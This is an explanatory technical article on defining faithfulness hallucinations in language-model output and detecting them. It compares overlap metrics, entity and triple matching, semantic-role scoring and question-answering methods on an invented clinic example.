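# Detecting faithfulness hallucinations with fact overlap and trained classifiers

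## Deciding what counts as unfaithful to the prompt

A faithfulness hallucination is output from a language model that contradicts its prompt or adds something the prompt does not support. The error matters most when the prompt includes a text that the output should be based on. This text, called the source, may be an article to summarise, passages that a search system has retrieved to help answer a question (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG), or the results of a software tool. An invented detail in a summary of a patient's record, for example, can do harm because the summary reads well.

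People can find such errors by comparing the output with the source, but this is slow and expensive, so researchers have built automatic detectors. Some measure overlap, the share of the output's words, names or facts that also appear in the source. Others are classifiers trained on source-claim pairs labeled faithful or unfaithful. Every detector depends on a decision about what counts as an error, and researchers have decided this differently.

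Part of the difficulty is that the meaning of "hallucination" has broadened. According to Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, machine translation researchers first used the word for translations that had nothing to do with the original sentence. Summarisation researchers extended it to any part of a summary that the document does not support, and it came to cover all kinds of false statements as language models became general assistants. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) still finds no consensus definition.

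### Faithful and true

Faithfulness is agreement with the source. Factuality is agreement with the real world. A claim can have either one without the other.

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of a claim that is true but unsupported. A model summarising a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith's candidacy for mayor of London correctly dated the election to 2016, but the article did not contain the year. The same summary called the candidate "Zac Goldwin", which was neither supported nor true. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a claim that is supported but false. A document places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars, and a user asks where the Games took place according to the document. The faithful answer is "Mars", and "Paris" would be unfaithful even though it is true.

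There is a practical reason to prefer "Mars", even though doing so may seem perverse. A faithfulness check needs only the text already in the prompt, whereas a factuality check needs some authority outside the model, which Bang and colleagues point out can be hard to define and even controversial. Evaluators can assess separately whether the source deserves trust.

Unsupported additions have also tended to be false. Maynez and colleagues had three annotators read each of 2,500 one-sentence summaries alongside its article, including some summaries written by journalists. More than 70% of the models' summaries contained hallucinated material, and over 90% of the additions from outside the article were wrong. Those models were small by present standards and encoded much less knowledge about the world, so the 90% figure should not be applied to current models. A modern model's additions may well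 be true more often than not, but they are still unfaithful if the article doesn't support them.

### The "according to" test

*FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines a claim *c* as faithful to a document *doc* if a generic reader would affirm the sentence "According to the given doc, c is true". The claim is hallucinated if it contradicts the document, misinterprets it, or cannot be verified from it.

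*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) had proposed nearly the same test four years earlier and set out how people should apply it. Annotators had to ignore whether the source was correct and whether the output answered the user's question. Even small additions counted against an output, so if the document gives 1904 as the year the New York subway opened, the answer "late 1904" fails. Annotators also had to settle what a sentence meant in context before judging it. For example, they could test "he was 25 years old" only after using the conversation to interpret it as "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released".

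The test assumes that the source doesn't contradict itself. In a trial run for *FaithBench*, a benchmark of hard summaries, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) found many passages that contradicted themselves and removed them. A RAG system can't rely on consistent sources, because two retrieved documents can easily disagree. Liu and colleagues therefore want every evaluation to declare a conflict policy, a rule for which text prevails.

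A claim is unfaithful if the source contradicts it, or if it is unsupported, meaning the source neither confirms it nor rules it out. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of each. In the first, the summary gives 2021 as the year the first Ebola vaccine was approved, but the source gives 2019. In the second, the source reports that clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine have begun, and the summary adds that China has started such trials.

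Researchers usually follow Ji and colleagues in calling contradicted claims intrinsic hallucinations and unsupported claims extrinsic ones, but some define the terms differently. Maynez and colleagues, who drew the distinction earlier, sorted errors by where the material came from. They classed "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan" as intrinsic because the summary had recombined terms found in the article, even though the article only failed to confirm that Khan had held the office. Bang and colleagues define extrinsic hallucination as inconsistency with the model's training data, and they count content that the input does not support as intrinsic. Rates of "extrinsic hallucination" from different papers may therefore measure different things.

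Not everyone treats an unsupported claim as an error. In Liu and colleagues' definition, each claim is true, false or unknown relative to a chosen reference, and an output is a hallucination only if it contains a false claim. For summaries and RAG answers, it is more useful to count unsupported claims as errors too, because readers cannot tell them from claims that come from the source.

### Instructions, context and logic

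A prompt normally contains both an instruction and a source, and output can be unfaithful to either. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) divides faithfulness hallucination into three kinds.

Instruction inconsistency is a departure from what the user asked for. For example, a user asks for a Spanish translation of the question "What is the capital of France?" and the model correctly answers that it is Paris instead of translating the question. Context inconsistency is a conflict with the text supplied, as when a passage states that the Nile rises in the Great Lakes region of central Africa and the summary states that it rises in mountain ranges. Logical inconsistency is a conflict within the output, as when a model solving 2x + 3 = 11 correctly reaches 2x = 8 and then concludes that x = 3.

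Huang and colleagues' wider scheme includes both faithfulness hallucination and "factuality hallucination". Bang and colleagues object to this scheme because, they argue, a factual error is not a hallucination if it matches what the model learned in training. Their objection does not affect the three kinds of unfaithfulness.

Most detectors only check answers against the context. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) includes a typical prompt for an LLM judge, a general language model used as a detector without special training. An answer passes if the context supports all the information in it, "irrespective of whether it is relevant to the QUESTION". A model asked for the length of the Nile could therefore pass by correctly repeating what the context says about where the river rises. Detecting answers that don't follow instructions requires other methods.

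Researchers who study reasoning also call a model's written reasoning faithful when it reflects the process that actually produced the answer. This sense is separate from faithfulness to a source, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) warns that many people confuse the two.

### A small example

A short invented source makes it possible to compare methods on the same input:

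> The clinic in Leeds opened in 2019. Dr Amara Osei founded it with Dr Paul Lindt. It treated 4,200 patients last year, and 310 of them were children.

Suppose that a model produces four sentences from it.

| Output | Relation to the source |
|---|---|
| A. "Amara Osei and Paul Lindt set up the Leeds clinic." | Supported paraphrase |
| B. "The Leeds clinic treated 310 patients last year." | Contradicted: 310 is the number of children, and the total is 4,200 |
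| C. "The clinic, which is free of charge, opened in 2019." | The date is supported; the detail about charges is unsupported |
| D. "The clinic treated about 3,900 adults last year." | Follows by subtraction |

Sentence A is faithful, although it shares few verbs with the source. Sentence B takes almost all its words and numbers from the source but is wrong. Sentence C adds that the clinic is free, which is easy to miss in a subordinate clause. This may be true, but a careful reader would not affirm that "according to the source, the clinic is free of charge."

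D is harder to classify. The figure 3,900 does not appear in the source, but a reader can reach it by subtracting 310 from 4,200, rounding 3,890 up, and assuming that every patient who was not a child was an adult. Most people would do this without noticing, and published conventions differ on whether such inferences are allowed.

Maynez and colleagues do not count as hallucination anything a reader can infer from the document, so D is faithful under their definition. Rashkin and colleagues define support to include arithmetic, but they told annotators to make no assumptions beyond the text. One of their hard cases is whether running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films support the claim that the "Lord of the Rings" trilogy lasts 558 minutes. Besides adding the times, the reader must know that the trilogy consists of those three films and assume that all the times refer to the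 theatrical versions. Rashkin and colleagues let users of their framework decide where to draw the line. Bao and colleagues have a category of "benign" hallucination for additions that world knowledge, common sense or logical reasoning supports, and an annotator could reasonably put D there.

Some inferences, such as subtraction, can be checked, but models also make inferences that are only plausible. *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad, 2024) describes a chat in which Greg and Betsy argue over who will collect Johnny from kindergarten. GPT-4's summary calls Johnny "their son", which neither of them says. Inferences of this type made up about 38% of the errors in summaries by GPT-4 and Alpaca-13B, compared with 1% for BART, an older and smaller model. The guess is harmless and perhaps helpful in a family chat, but it is dangerous for a model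 to infer from talk about blood sugar that a patient has diabetes. A single rule is therefore unlikely to suit every use.

The choice can change results considerably. Bao and colleagues computed the hallucination rates of ten models on the same summaries under three counting rules. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a rate of 49% when only "unwanted" hallucinations counted, 62% when doubtful cases were included, and 84% when benign ones were added, and it fell from fourth place to joint seventh. GPT-4o ranked first under the two narrower rules, but GPT-3.5-Turbo ranked first under the widest. These rates are high because the benchmark consists of summaries on which detectors had disagreed, so they don't indicate how often the models hallucinate in ordinary use. Anyone who measures faithfulness needs to decide how to treat inferences beforehand and publish that rule with the result.

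A sensible rule for the clinic is to allow arithmetic on figures in the source, including ordinary rounding, but not facts from outside it. Under this rule, D is faithful and C is not.

### From single claims to a score

Most detection methods split the output into parts, compare each part with the source, and combine the verdicts, though the details vary.

The parts may be sentences or atomic claims, which are short statements that each state one fact. Sentence C contains two atomic claims, one about the date and one about charges. Splitting them keeps the supported claim from masking the other. Liu and colleagues call the extraction method a design decision and warn that it should preserve hedges, so "X is likely true" must not become "X is true".

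For combining, the strict rule is that one bad claim makes the whole output unfaithful. Rashkin and colleagues apply it, and it is the natural reading of the formula in Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*. With *R* for the reference text and *a* for the answer, they write

y_faith(a, R) = 1 if there is a claim c in a such that R ⊭ c, and 0 otherwise,

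where R ⊭ c means that R does not provide sufficient evidence for c. The alternative is to report a proportion. By sentences, two of the four clinic outputs are faithful, or 50%. By atomic claims, with A split into one claim for each founder and C into its two halves, four of six are, or 67%. The text is identical in both counts.

Some detectors judge the whole output instead of splitting it into claims. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, tested the same detectors both ways on four datasets. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of unfaithful outputs caught and the share of faithful outputs passed. Random guessing scores 50%. A MiniCheck classifier with 355 million parameters did better on separate claims (68.8%) than on whole summaries (62.5%), while a version with 7 billion parameters did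 slightly better on whole summaries (73.5% against 71.2%). Splitting seems to help weaker detectors more, though two models are limited evidence.

Three other measures recur throughout the literature. Treat "unfaithful" as the thing to be found. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are unfaithful, and it falls with every false alarm, a faithful claim that the detector flags. Recall is the share of unfaithful items that the detector flags, and it falls with every miss. F1 is their harmonic mean:

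F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score is high only when precision and recall are both high. Researchers differ over which class they treat as positive (Si and colleagues code a faithful claim as 1, while Valjakka and colleagues code a hallucination as 1), so a reported precision is hard to interpret without knowing which class is positive.

Suppose a detector flags B, C and D. Under the rule that permits subtraction, two of its three flags are right and it has missed nothing, which gives a precision of 0.67, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.8. Under a rule that forbids subtraction, D is unfaithful too, so all three scores are 1. A detector's score therefore depends on the rule followed by the people who label the data, and those people also disagree with one another.

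Valjakka and colleagues show how much an LLM judge's verdicts can depend on the criterion in its prompt. They had people label answers to general-knowledge questions for factual correctness, and compared the labels with the verdicts of LLM judges that saw a short reference answer. Of 300 answers by the model Mistral-7B, people marked 153 as wrong. When the prompt asked about faithfulness to the reference, GPT-5.4 flagged all 153 but also 144 correct answers, for a precision of 52% and an F1 of 0.68. When the prompt asked about factual correctness, it flagged only 40 correct answers and missed 17 wrong ones, and F1 rose to 0.83. Many of the 144 were probably unfaithful as well as correct, since an answer that adds a true detail is unfaithful to a short reference. Claude Opus 4.7, given the same answers and faithfulness prompt, flagged only 28 correct answers. It apparently interpreted the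 prompt more leniently, which is a reason to write the criterion out in full.

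## Measuring the overlap of words, names and relations

The simplest detectors count what the output and its source have in common. The survey *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (2022) lists three things that researchers count: n-grams (runs of *n* consecutive words), named entities such as people and places, and relations between entities. Word counts are simple to compute. Relation counts can catch errors that word counts miss, but they depend on software that also makes errors.

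### Words and phrases

The best-known n-gram metrics are ROUGE, which comes from research on summarisation, and BLEU, which comes from machine translation. Both normally compare a model's text with a reference, a text that a person has written for the same task. A match with the reference is weak evidence of faithfulness, because the person may have added things that are not in the source. Some researchers therefore apply the same metrics to the source, usually as a baseline for a more elaborate method, as in *MQAG* (2023). The share of the output's n-grams that the source contains is

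P_n = Σ min(count of g in output, count of g in source) / number of n-grams in output

where the sum runs over the distinct n-grams g in the output. Because the formula takes the smaller count, an output gains nothing by repeating a source word.

This is a precision, because it divides by the size of the output. ROUGE is traditionally a recall, which divides by the size of the reference. Recall against a source measures how much of the source the output covers, which has little to do with faithfulness. Sentence A about the clinic is faithful, but its recall is 29% because it accounts for only 8 of the source's 28 words. An output that copied the whole source and added the unsupported claim "Treatment is free" would have a recall of 100%. Precision is the better measure of faithfulness because it falls when a model adds something but not when the model leaves something out.

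| Output | Faithful? | Words found in source | Word pairs found in source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. "Amara Osei and Paul Lindt set up the Leeds clinic." | Yes | 8/10 (80%) | 2/9 (22%) |
| B. "The Leeds clinic treated 310 patients last year." | No | 8/8 (100%) | 2/7 (29%) |
| C. "The clinic, which is free of charge, opened in 2019." | No | 6/10 (60%) | 3/9 (33%) |
| D. "The clinic treated about 3,900 adults last year." | Yes | 5/8 (62.5%) | 2/7 (29%) |

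No threshold separates the faithful sentences from the others. A threshold low enough to pass D also passes B, a false statement made entirely of words from the source. Counting pairs of words partly accounts for word order but gives worse results. A ranks last because it is a paraphrase, and C ranks first because it copies "opened in 2019" exactly.

In *Assessing The Factual Accuracy of Generated Text*, Goodrich, Rao and colleagues (2019) showed the same weakness on a larger scale. They took the opening sections of Wikipedia articles and swapped dates, places or people within each one. In their example, they swapped the date and place of Barack Obama's birth with those of his wedding. The corrupted texts still scored 97% on ROUGE-1, which counts single words, and 94% on ROUGE-2, which counts word pairs.

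Word overlap gives some evidence of faithfulness. Summaries that copy sentences from the source are mostly faithful, and *FEQA* (2020) reports that factual errors become more frequent as models copy less. Low overlap is therefore a reason to check a summary more closely, but it can result from paraphrasing as well as from invented content.

### Dialogue and tables

A chatbot's reply contains greetings and opinions as well as facts, so comparing it with a person's reply largely measures conversational ability. *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (2021) uses Knowledge F1, an F1 score for the word overlap between the chatbot's reply and the passage that a person relied on when replying at the same point in the conversation. The metric works only for datasets that record which passage the person used. Chatbots that retrieved documents outscored those that did not, and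 the gap was much wider on Knowledge F1 than on ordinary F1 against the human reply. This suggests that the chatbots with retrieval were using relevant knowledge.

Because Knowledge F1 includes recall, it can give an unfaithful reply a higher score than a short correct one. Suppose a user asks when the clinic opened, and the passage is "The clinic in Leeds opened in 2019." The reply "In 2019" has a precision of 1 but a recall of only 2/7, so its Knowledge F1 is 0.44. Sentence C, with its invented detail about charges, has a precision of 5/10 and a recall of 5/7, so it scores 0.59.

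Systems that describe tables in words raise a different problem, because the references are often unfaithful to the tables. Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues (2019), in *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation*, studied WikiBio, a dataset of tables about people with matching text from Wikipedia. They found that 62% of the references mentioned something absent from the table. One reference describes Michael Dahlquist as a drummer in the Seattle band Silkworm, but the table does not name the band. A description that put him in the Grateful Dead got a BLEU score of 0.79, while one that called him a drummer from Seattle, which the table supports, got only 0.73.

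Their metric, PARENT, uses both the table and the reference. An n-gram gets full credit if the reference contains it. Otherwise it gets partial credit w(g), the share of its words that occur in the table:

precision_n = Σ [p(g) + (1 − p(g)) × w(g)] × count(g) / Σ count(g)

Here count(g) is how often g occurs in the output, and p(g) is the share of those occurrences that the reference matches. For example, "Seattle band" has a w of 0.5 because the table contains "Seattle" but not "band". PARENT takes the geometric mean of the precisions for n-grams of one to four words and combines it with recall against both the reference and the table. It gave the Grateful Dead description 0.76 and the Seattle one 0.84.

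Dhingra and colleagues collected 8,800 judgements in which crowd workers chose the better of two descriptions, most of them written by 16 models. PARENT's average correlation with the resulting human scores for the models was 0.84, compared with 0.48 for BLEU and −0.03 for ROUGE. The workers also considered naturalness and informativeness, so these figures do not measure faithfulness alone. PARENT is much better at ranking models than at judging single outputs, since it agreed with the workers on only about 60% of individual pairs, and guessing would give 50%.

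Giving full credit to anything in the reference is risky when the reference itself goes beyond the table. Dhingra and colleagues considered it unlikely that a system would produce the same extra words, which was reasonable in 2019. A current model may well know from its training that Dahlquist played in Silkworm. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Faithful Neural Table-to-Text Generation with Content-Matching Constraints*, removed the reference altogether. The precision in their version, PARENT-T, is

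precision_n = Σ w(g) × count(g) / Σ count(g)

and its recall measures how much of the table the text covers. Of the five models they tested, the best had an average precision of only 44%, probably in part because linking words such as "was" and "who" seldom occur in tables. PARENT-T is therefore useful for comparing models on the same tables, but its precision is not the percentage of the text that is faithful.

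### Names and figures

Some words matter more than others. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2019) reports that summarisers' errors most often involve wrong names, numbers and pronouns. Nan, Nallapati and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-level Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, accordingly count only named entities, which they find with standard software. Their measure is

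entity precision = N(h ∩ s) / N(h)

where N(h) is the number of entities in the output and N(h ∩ s) is the number of those that also occur in the source. It catches errors such as a summary that compares coffee drinkers in Italy and the Netherlands with those in the UK, when the article never mentions the UK.

An entity of several words counts as found if any part of it, apart from words such as "the", occurs in the source. This lenient rule allows "Barack Obama" to match "Obama", but it would also pass "Zac Goldwin", the non-existent candidate in the example from Maynez and colleagues, because the article contains "Zac".

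Nan and colleagues ignore dates, times and numerals because the same value can be written in many forms. The clinic text is mostly about figures, so a useful check has to include them. Entity precision is then 3/3 for A, 2/2 for B, 1/1 for C and 0/1 for D, so the check flags only D, which is faithful. B passes because the source contains 310, and C passes because its invented detail contains neither a name nor a figure.

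Researchers have also used entity precision to clean training data. In XSum, a dataset of BBC articles, the reference summary is the article's opening sentence and the source is the rest of the article. Nan and colleagues found that only 79% of the entities in these references also occurred in the source, so a model trained on them learns to add names. They removed every training example with an unmatched entity, about a third of the total, and retrained the summarisation model BART. Its entity precision rose from 93.6% to 98.2%, with almost no loss in ROUGE. They used the same measure to filter the data and evaluate the result, so the improvement shows that the model invented fewer names, but not that it made fewer errors of other kinds.

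### Relations

Sentence B gets past every count so far because its error lies in the connection between a correct figure and the word "patients". To catch it, a metric has to compare whole facts. Goodrich and colleagues represent a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Barack Obama, president of, United States). The share of the output's triples that the source also contains is

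score = |T_x ∩ T_y| / |T_y|

where T_x is the set of triples from the source and T_y the set from the output. For the sentence "Brad Pitt was born in 1961", compared with a text that gives the year as 1963, ROUGE-1 is 0.83 and the triple score is 0.

A person reading the clinic text might extract six triples: (clinic, located in, Leeds), (clinic, opened in, 2019), (Osei, founded, clinic), (Lindt, founded, clinic), (clinic, patients last year, 4,200) and (clinic, children treated last year, 310). The four output sentences then score as follows.

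| Output | Triples | Found in source |
|---|---|---|
| A | (Osei, founded, clinic), (Lindt, founded, clinic), (clinic, located in, Leeds) | 3/3 |
| B | (clinic, located in, Leeds), (clinic, patients last year, 310) | 1/2 |
| C | (clinic, opened in, 2019), (clinic, charges, none) | 1/2 |
| D | (clinic, adults treated last year, 3,900) | 0/1 |

Matching triples catches both B and C. It also wrongly flags D, because no triple from the source contains 3,900 and the matching involves no arithmetic.

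*MQAG* attributes the formula above to Goodrich and colleagues, but their original metric differs in two ways. It compares the output with a reference summary instead of the source, and it counts an output triple only if the reference has a triple with the same subject and relation. If the clinic text were the reference, this rule would still catch the error in B, since both texts give a number of patients. But it would drop the triple about charges from C, which would then score 1/1, and it would leave D with nothing to score. The original metric therefore detects contradicted claims but not unsupported ones.

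The triples in the table match neatly because a person chose the relation names. Software for open information extraction (OpenIE) takes them from the text, so it can produce (Person, born in, town) and (Town, is the birthplace of, Person) from two sentences with the same meaning. Comparing OpenIE triples would probably raise a false alarm on sentence A, because "set up" does not match "founded". Goodrich and colleagues instead use a fixed schema, a closed list of relations taken from the database Wikidata, so that differently worded sentences can yield the same triple. However, this method ignores facts outside the list, so sentence C passes if the list has no relation for charges.

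Extraction is also error-prone. Goodrich and colleagues trained an extraction model on Wikipedia articles that they had matched automatically with Wikidata entries. It had a precision of 72% and a recall of 56%, with an F1 of 96% on dates of birth but only 54% on the cast members of films. Some of the apparent errors were correct facts that the automatic labelling had missed. When people checked the supposedly false triples from 30 articles, they judged 78% to be true. Still, a fact that the extractor misses in the source causes a false alarm when it appears in the output, and a fact that it misses in the output is never checked.

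These errors may explain why triples did not clearly beat ROUGE in a test where four people rated the accuracy of 30 generated summaries on random Wikipedia topics. The best version of the triple metric had a correlation of 0.45 with the ratings, compared with 0.44 for ROUGE-2 and only 0.13 for open extraction. With so few summaries, the 0.01 difference between the triple metric and ROUGE-2 is too small to show which is better.

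### Semantic roles

Triples also omit much of a sentence, such as when and where something happened and whether the verb was negated. SRLScore, introduced in *Evaluating Factual Consistency of Texts with Semantic Role Labeling* (2023), uses software to identify who did what to whom. For each verb, it fills up to seven slots: agent, negation, relation, patient (the person or thing acted on), recipient, time and location. A sentence about Mueller giving Mary a book yesterday in Berlin becomes (Mueller, none, gave, a book, Mary, yesterday, in Berlin), and rewording it in the passive should not change the tuple.

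SRLScore compares each output tuple *f* with every source tuple *f′* and keeps the best match. It then averages over the output's tuples:

SRLScore = (1 / |F_S|) × Σ_f max_f′ S(f | f′)

S(f | f′) = Σ_i w_i × sim(f_i, f′_i) / Σ_i w_i

F_S is the set of output tuples, and w_i is the weight of slot i. The sums in the second line cover only the slots that the output tuple fills, so leaving out a date does not lower a summary's score. The similarity function can give partial credit, such as the share of words that two slots have in common.

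SRLScore's correlation with human ratings was 0.67 on one set of news summaries and 0.20 on summaries from XSum. A version that used triples and the matching rule of Goodrich and colleagues had correlations of 0.45 and 0.05. SRLScore was not significantly better than other specialised metrics of the time. Its low correlation on XSum, where summaries paraphrase heavily, shows how much it still depends on wording.

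Two of SRLScore's errors illustrate the problem. One article reported the retirement of the cricketer Chris Tremlett, but the summary called him James. Annotators rated the summary inconsistent, but SRLScore gave it 0.87 because nearly everything else matched. Another article reported that the head of the advertising group Dentsu was "to step down" after an employee's suicide. The summary said he would "resign", which annotators accepted, but SRLScore gave it 0.10.

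The same happens with the clinic example. Suppose that all slots have equal weight, that similarity is the share of the output's words that match, and that the software has correctly linked "it" to the clinic in Leeds. Sentence B scores 0.88 because it matches the source fully on agent, verb and time, and half on the patient slot ("310 patients" against "4,200 patients"). Sentence A scores only 0.47 because "set up" does not match "founded" and Osei is the only agent in the source.

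An average score can hide a single mistake, even though people tend to reject a summary for one. A metric could instead use the lowest score of any slot, following the strict rule that one bad claim makes the whole output unfaithful. This would catch the James Tremlett error, but any paraphrase or labelling error would also make a faithful summary fail.

### The 2020 study of human judgements

Maynez and colleagues tested ROUGE against human judgements of faithfulness. They used 2,500 summaries of 500 XSum articles, with four summaries of each article by different neural models and one by the BBC journalist. A summary counted as hallucinated if all three annotators marked at least one word in it as unsupported. The best model, the only one of the four to start from a pretrained language model, hallucinated in 73% of its summaries, and the worst in 79%. The figure was 77% for the journalists,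 whose opening sentences often contain details that the rest of the article does not repeat. The journalists misrepresented material from the article less often, in 7% of summaries compared with 17% to 20% for the models.

The researchers then measured how well automatic scores tracked these judgements. The rank correlation with faithfulness was 0.20 for ROUGE-1 and 0.16 for ROUGE-2. An entailment model, which judges whether one text supports another, reached 0.43 although it was trained on pairs of single sentences rather than articles with summaries. OpenIE triples did not help, since all the models scored poorly on them and did not differ significantly.

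This result is strong evidence against using ROUGE in the usual way, but weaker evidence about overlap with the source. The ROUGE scores compared each summary with the journalist's sentence, and 77% of those sentences contained unsupported material. A model that made the same unsupported addition as the journalist would have scored higher for it. The models are old, but anyone who evaluates on XSum still faces the problem with the references.

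### Overlap as a first check

Researchers still develop overlap metrics, partly to decide which outputs a person should read. Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization*, measure how far a summary departs from the wording of its source. If c_S is the share of the summary's words that the source contains, and c_R is the same share for a human reference, their abstraction ratio is

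AR = (1 − c_S)³ / (1 − c_R)³

with a tiny constant added to the denominator to prevent division by zero. A ratio above 1 means that the model has departed further from the source than the human writer did. Katwe and colleagues treat a ratio above 2, calculated on pairs of words, as a sign of high hallucination risk. Among summaries of 50 articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, this rule flagged 22 by the model Pegasus and 2 by BART.

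The flags depend only on the ratio, so they do not show that those 22 summaries contained errors. A good paraphrase raises the ratio as much as invented content does. When calculated on single words, the ratio for sentence B is 0, the lowest possible value, whichever reference is used.

Tuples are also still in use, and they show which fact failed to match. *FactSim* (2026) compares facts from summaries of product reviews with facts from the reviews. In one case, a summary by GPT-3.5-turbo yielded the tuple (pendant, recommended), which none of the reviews contained. The summary also left out (price, affordable), which was in the reviews. The recommendation needs checking because no reviewer made it, but the missing price is only an omission. Later methods still compare facts, but they replace tuples with questions or atomic claims, which need no fixed list of relations.

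Simple overlap is most useful for checking names and figures that the output should repeat exactly, such as doses, dates or account numbers. The software first has to convert each value to a standard form, so that "4,200" matches "4200", and it should match only whole names and numbers to avoid the "Zac Goldwin" problem. It can then list every item missing from the source. For the clinic, the list contains only 3,900, which a reader can confirm by subtraction in a few seconds. An empty list is much weaker evidence, because B would produce one too.

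## Checking the output question by question or claim by claim

Two groups of methods are designed to compare facts regardless of wording. One generates questions from the output and compares the answers found in the output with those found in the source. The other splits the output into atomic claims and checks each against the source.

### Answering the same questions from both texts

QAGS, which Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020) introduced in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, works in four steps:

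1. Standard software picks names and noun phrases from the summary as possible answers.
2. A question-generation model writes questions that have those answers. QAGS discards poor questions and keeps the 20 most probable.
3. A question-answering model answers each question twice, once from the summary and once from the source. It can also return "unanswerable".
4. QAGS compares each pair of answers by word overlap and averages the results:

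QAGS = (1/K) Σ F1(answer from source, answer from summary)

where K is the number of questions. In one example, a summary of a rugby report credits Kevin Sinfield with his first try of the season, but the report credits Joel Moon. The two answers to "Who scored their first try of the season?" have no words in common, so the question scores 0.

On 235 summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, QAGS had a correlation of 0.55 with human judgements of consistency, compared with 0.30 for the best n-gram metric. On 239 XSum summaries, which paraphrase more, the figures were only 0.17 and 0.13. The correlation for QAGS on the CNN and Daily Mail summaries rose from 0.42 with five questions to 0.58 with 50.

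*FEQA* uses nearly the same procedure but treats the phrase picked from the summary as the expected answer, so the model only has to answer from the source. Its scores correlated with human ratings of single sentences at 0.32 on CNN/Daily Mail and 0.26 on XSum. Word overlap with the source had a correlation of 0.13 on CNN/Daily Mail and no significant correlation on XSum.

In a manual check of 100 question-answer pairs from FEQA, about 94% of the questions were sound, but the answering model behaved correctly on only 78%. Word overlap also penalised some correct answers, such as "Donald Trump" where the summary had "the President of the United States Donald Trump". Wording therefore still affects the score, although only in short answers instead of whole sentences.

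Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2021), in *QuestEval*, added questions in the other direction. Besides the precision described above, their metric has a recall, which measures whether the summary answers questions drawn from the source:

recall = Σ W(q) × (1 − P(unanswerable from summary)) / Σ W(q)

Here W(q) is a learned estimate of how important question q is, which is needed because a good summary leaves out minor details. QuestEval is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It correlates with relevance ratings at 0.39, compared with 0.22 for precision alone. Precision alone correlates better with consistency ratings, at 0.47 compared with 0.42, so it is the better choice when the only goal is to detect unfaithful claims.

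In *QAFactEval*, Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested which part of such a system matters most by changing one part at a time and measuring average balanced accuracy on the validation data of SummaC, a collection of six datasets of labelled summaries.

| Version of QAFactEval | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best combination | 77.5% |
| Weakest answering model | 75.7% |
| Answers must match exactly | 68.4% |
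| No filter for bad questions and no penalty for unanswerable ones | 67.4% |
| Weakest question generator | 67.0% |
| Questions about named entities only | 66.4% |

Fabbri and colleagues identify question generation and the handling of unanswerable questions as critical, although asking only about names lowered performance slightly more than changing either. The choice of answering model made little difference. The best generator wrote long, clumsy questions of about 17 tokens that copied most of the summary sentence, which made them easier to answer than shorter, more fluent ones. On the test data, QAFactEval reached 77.8%, compared with 68.2% for QuestEval and 75.7% for the best entailment model.

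*MQAG* avoids comparing answers as text. One model writes a question and its answer from the summary, and a second model adds three wrong options. An answering model then assigns a probability to each option, once from the source and once from the summary. The distance between the two sets of probabilities is

D = ½ Σ |P(option | source) − P(option | summary)|

and the score is 1 minus the average distance. Suppose that the options for the number of patients treated are 310, 4,200, 2,019 and 3,890. The model might give them probabilities of 0.05, 0.90, 0.03 and 0.02 from the clinic source, and 0.94, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.02 from sentence B. The distance is then 0.89 and the score 0.11, so MQAG would catch the error. However, the wrong options come from a model that sees only the summary, so they may not include 4,200. In that case the answering model might choose 310 from the source as well, because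 no other option appears there.

MQAG correlated more strongly with human judgements than QAGS, FEQA and QuestEval on five of six tests. Results for the older metrics vary so much between papers that the size of MQAG's lead is uncertain, and only comparisons within the same experiment are safe. On the 235 summaries used to test QAGS, for example, QuestEval had a correlation of 0.51 when Fabbri and colleagues ran it and 0.25 in the MQAG experiments.

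### Questions that inherit the error

The clinic example shows why a failed question may not point to the wrong phrase. Question-based metrics may therefore explain their scores less well than they seem to.

Sentence B contains the phrases "the Leeds clinic", "310 patients" and "last year". The table gives a plausible question for each, with scores for two answering models. The lenient model answers a question despite its false assumption, while the strict one returns "unanswerable".

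| Phrase | Question | Lenient model | Strict model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 310 patients | How many patients did the Leeds clinic treat last year? | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The Leeds clinic | Who treated 310 patients last year? | 0.8 | 0 |
| Last year | When did the Leeds clinic treat 310 patients? | 1 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.77 | 0.17 |

The wrong figure scores 0.5 because "310 patients" and "4,200 patients" share a word. With the lenient model, B gets a fairly high score. With the strict model, B gets a suitably low score, but only the phrase with the wrong figure scores above zero.

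Sentence C has a different problem because it can score 1 despite its invented detail. If the software picks "the clinic" and "2019", the questions "What opened in 2019?" and "When did the clinic open?" both get matching answers. The invented detail affects the score only if the software also picks "charge", or if a generator copies the detail into another question. For example, "When did the clinic, which is free of charge, open?" would lead a strict model to reject the correct date.

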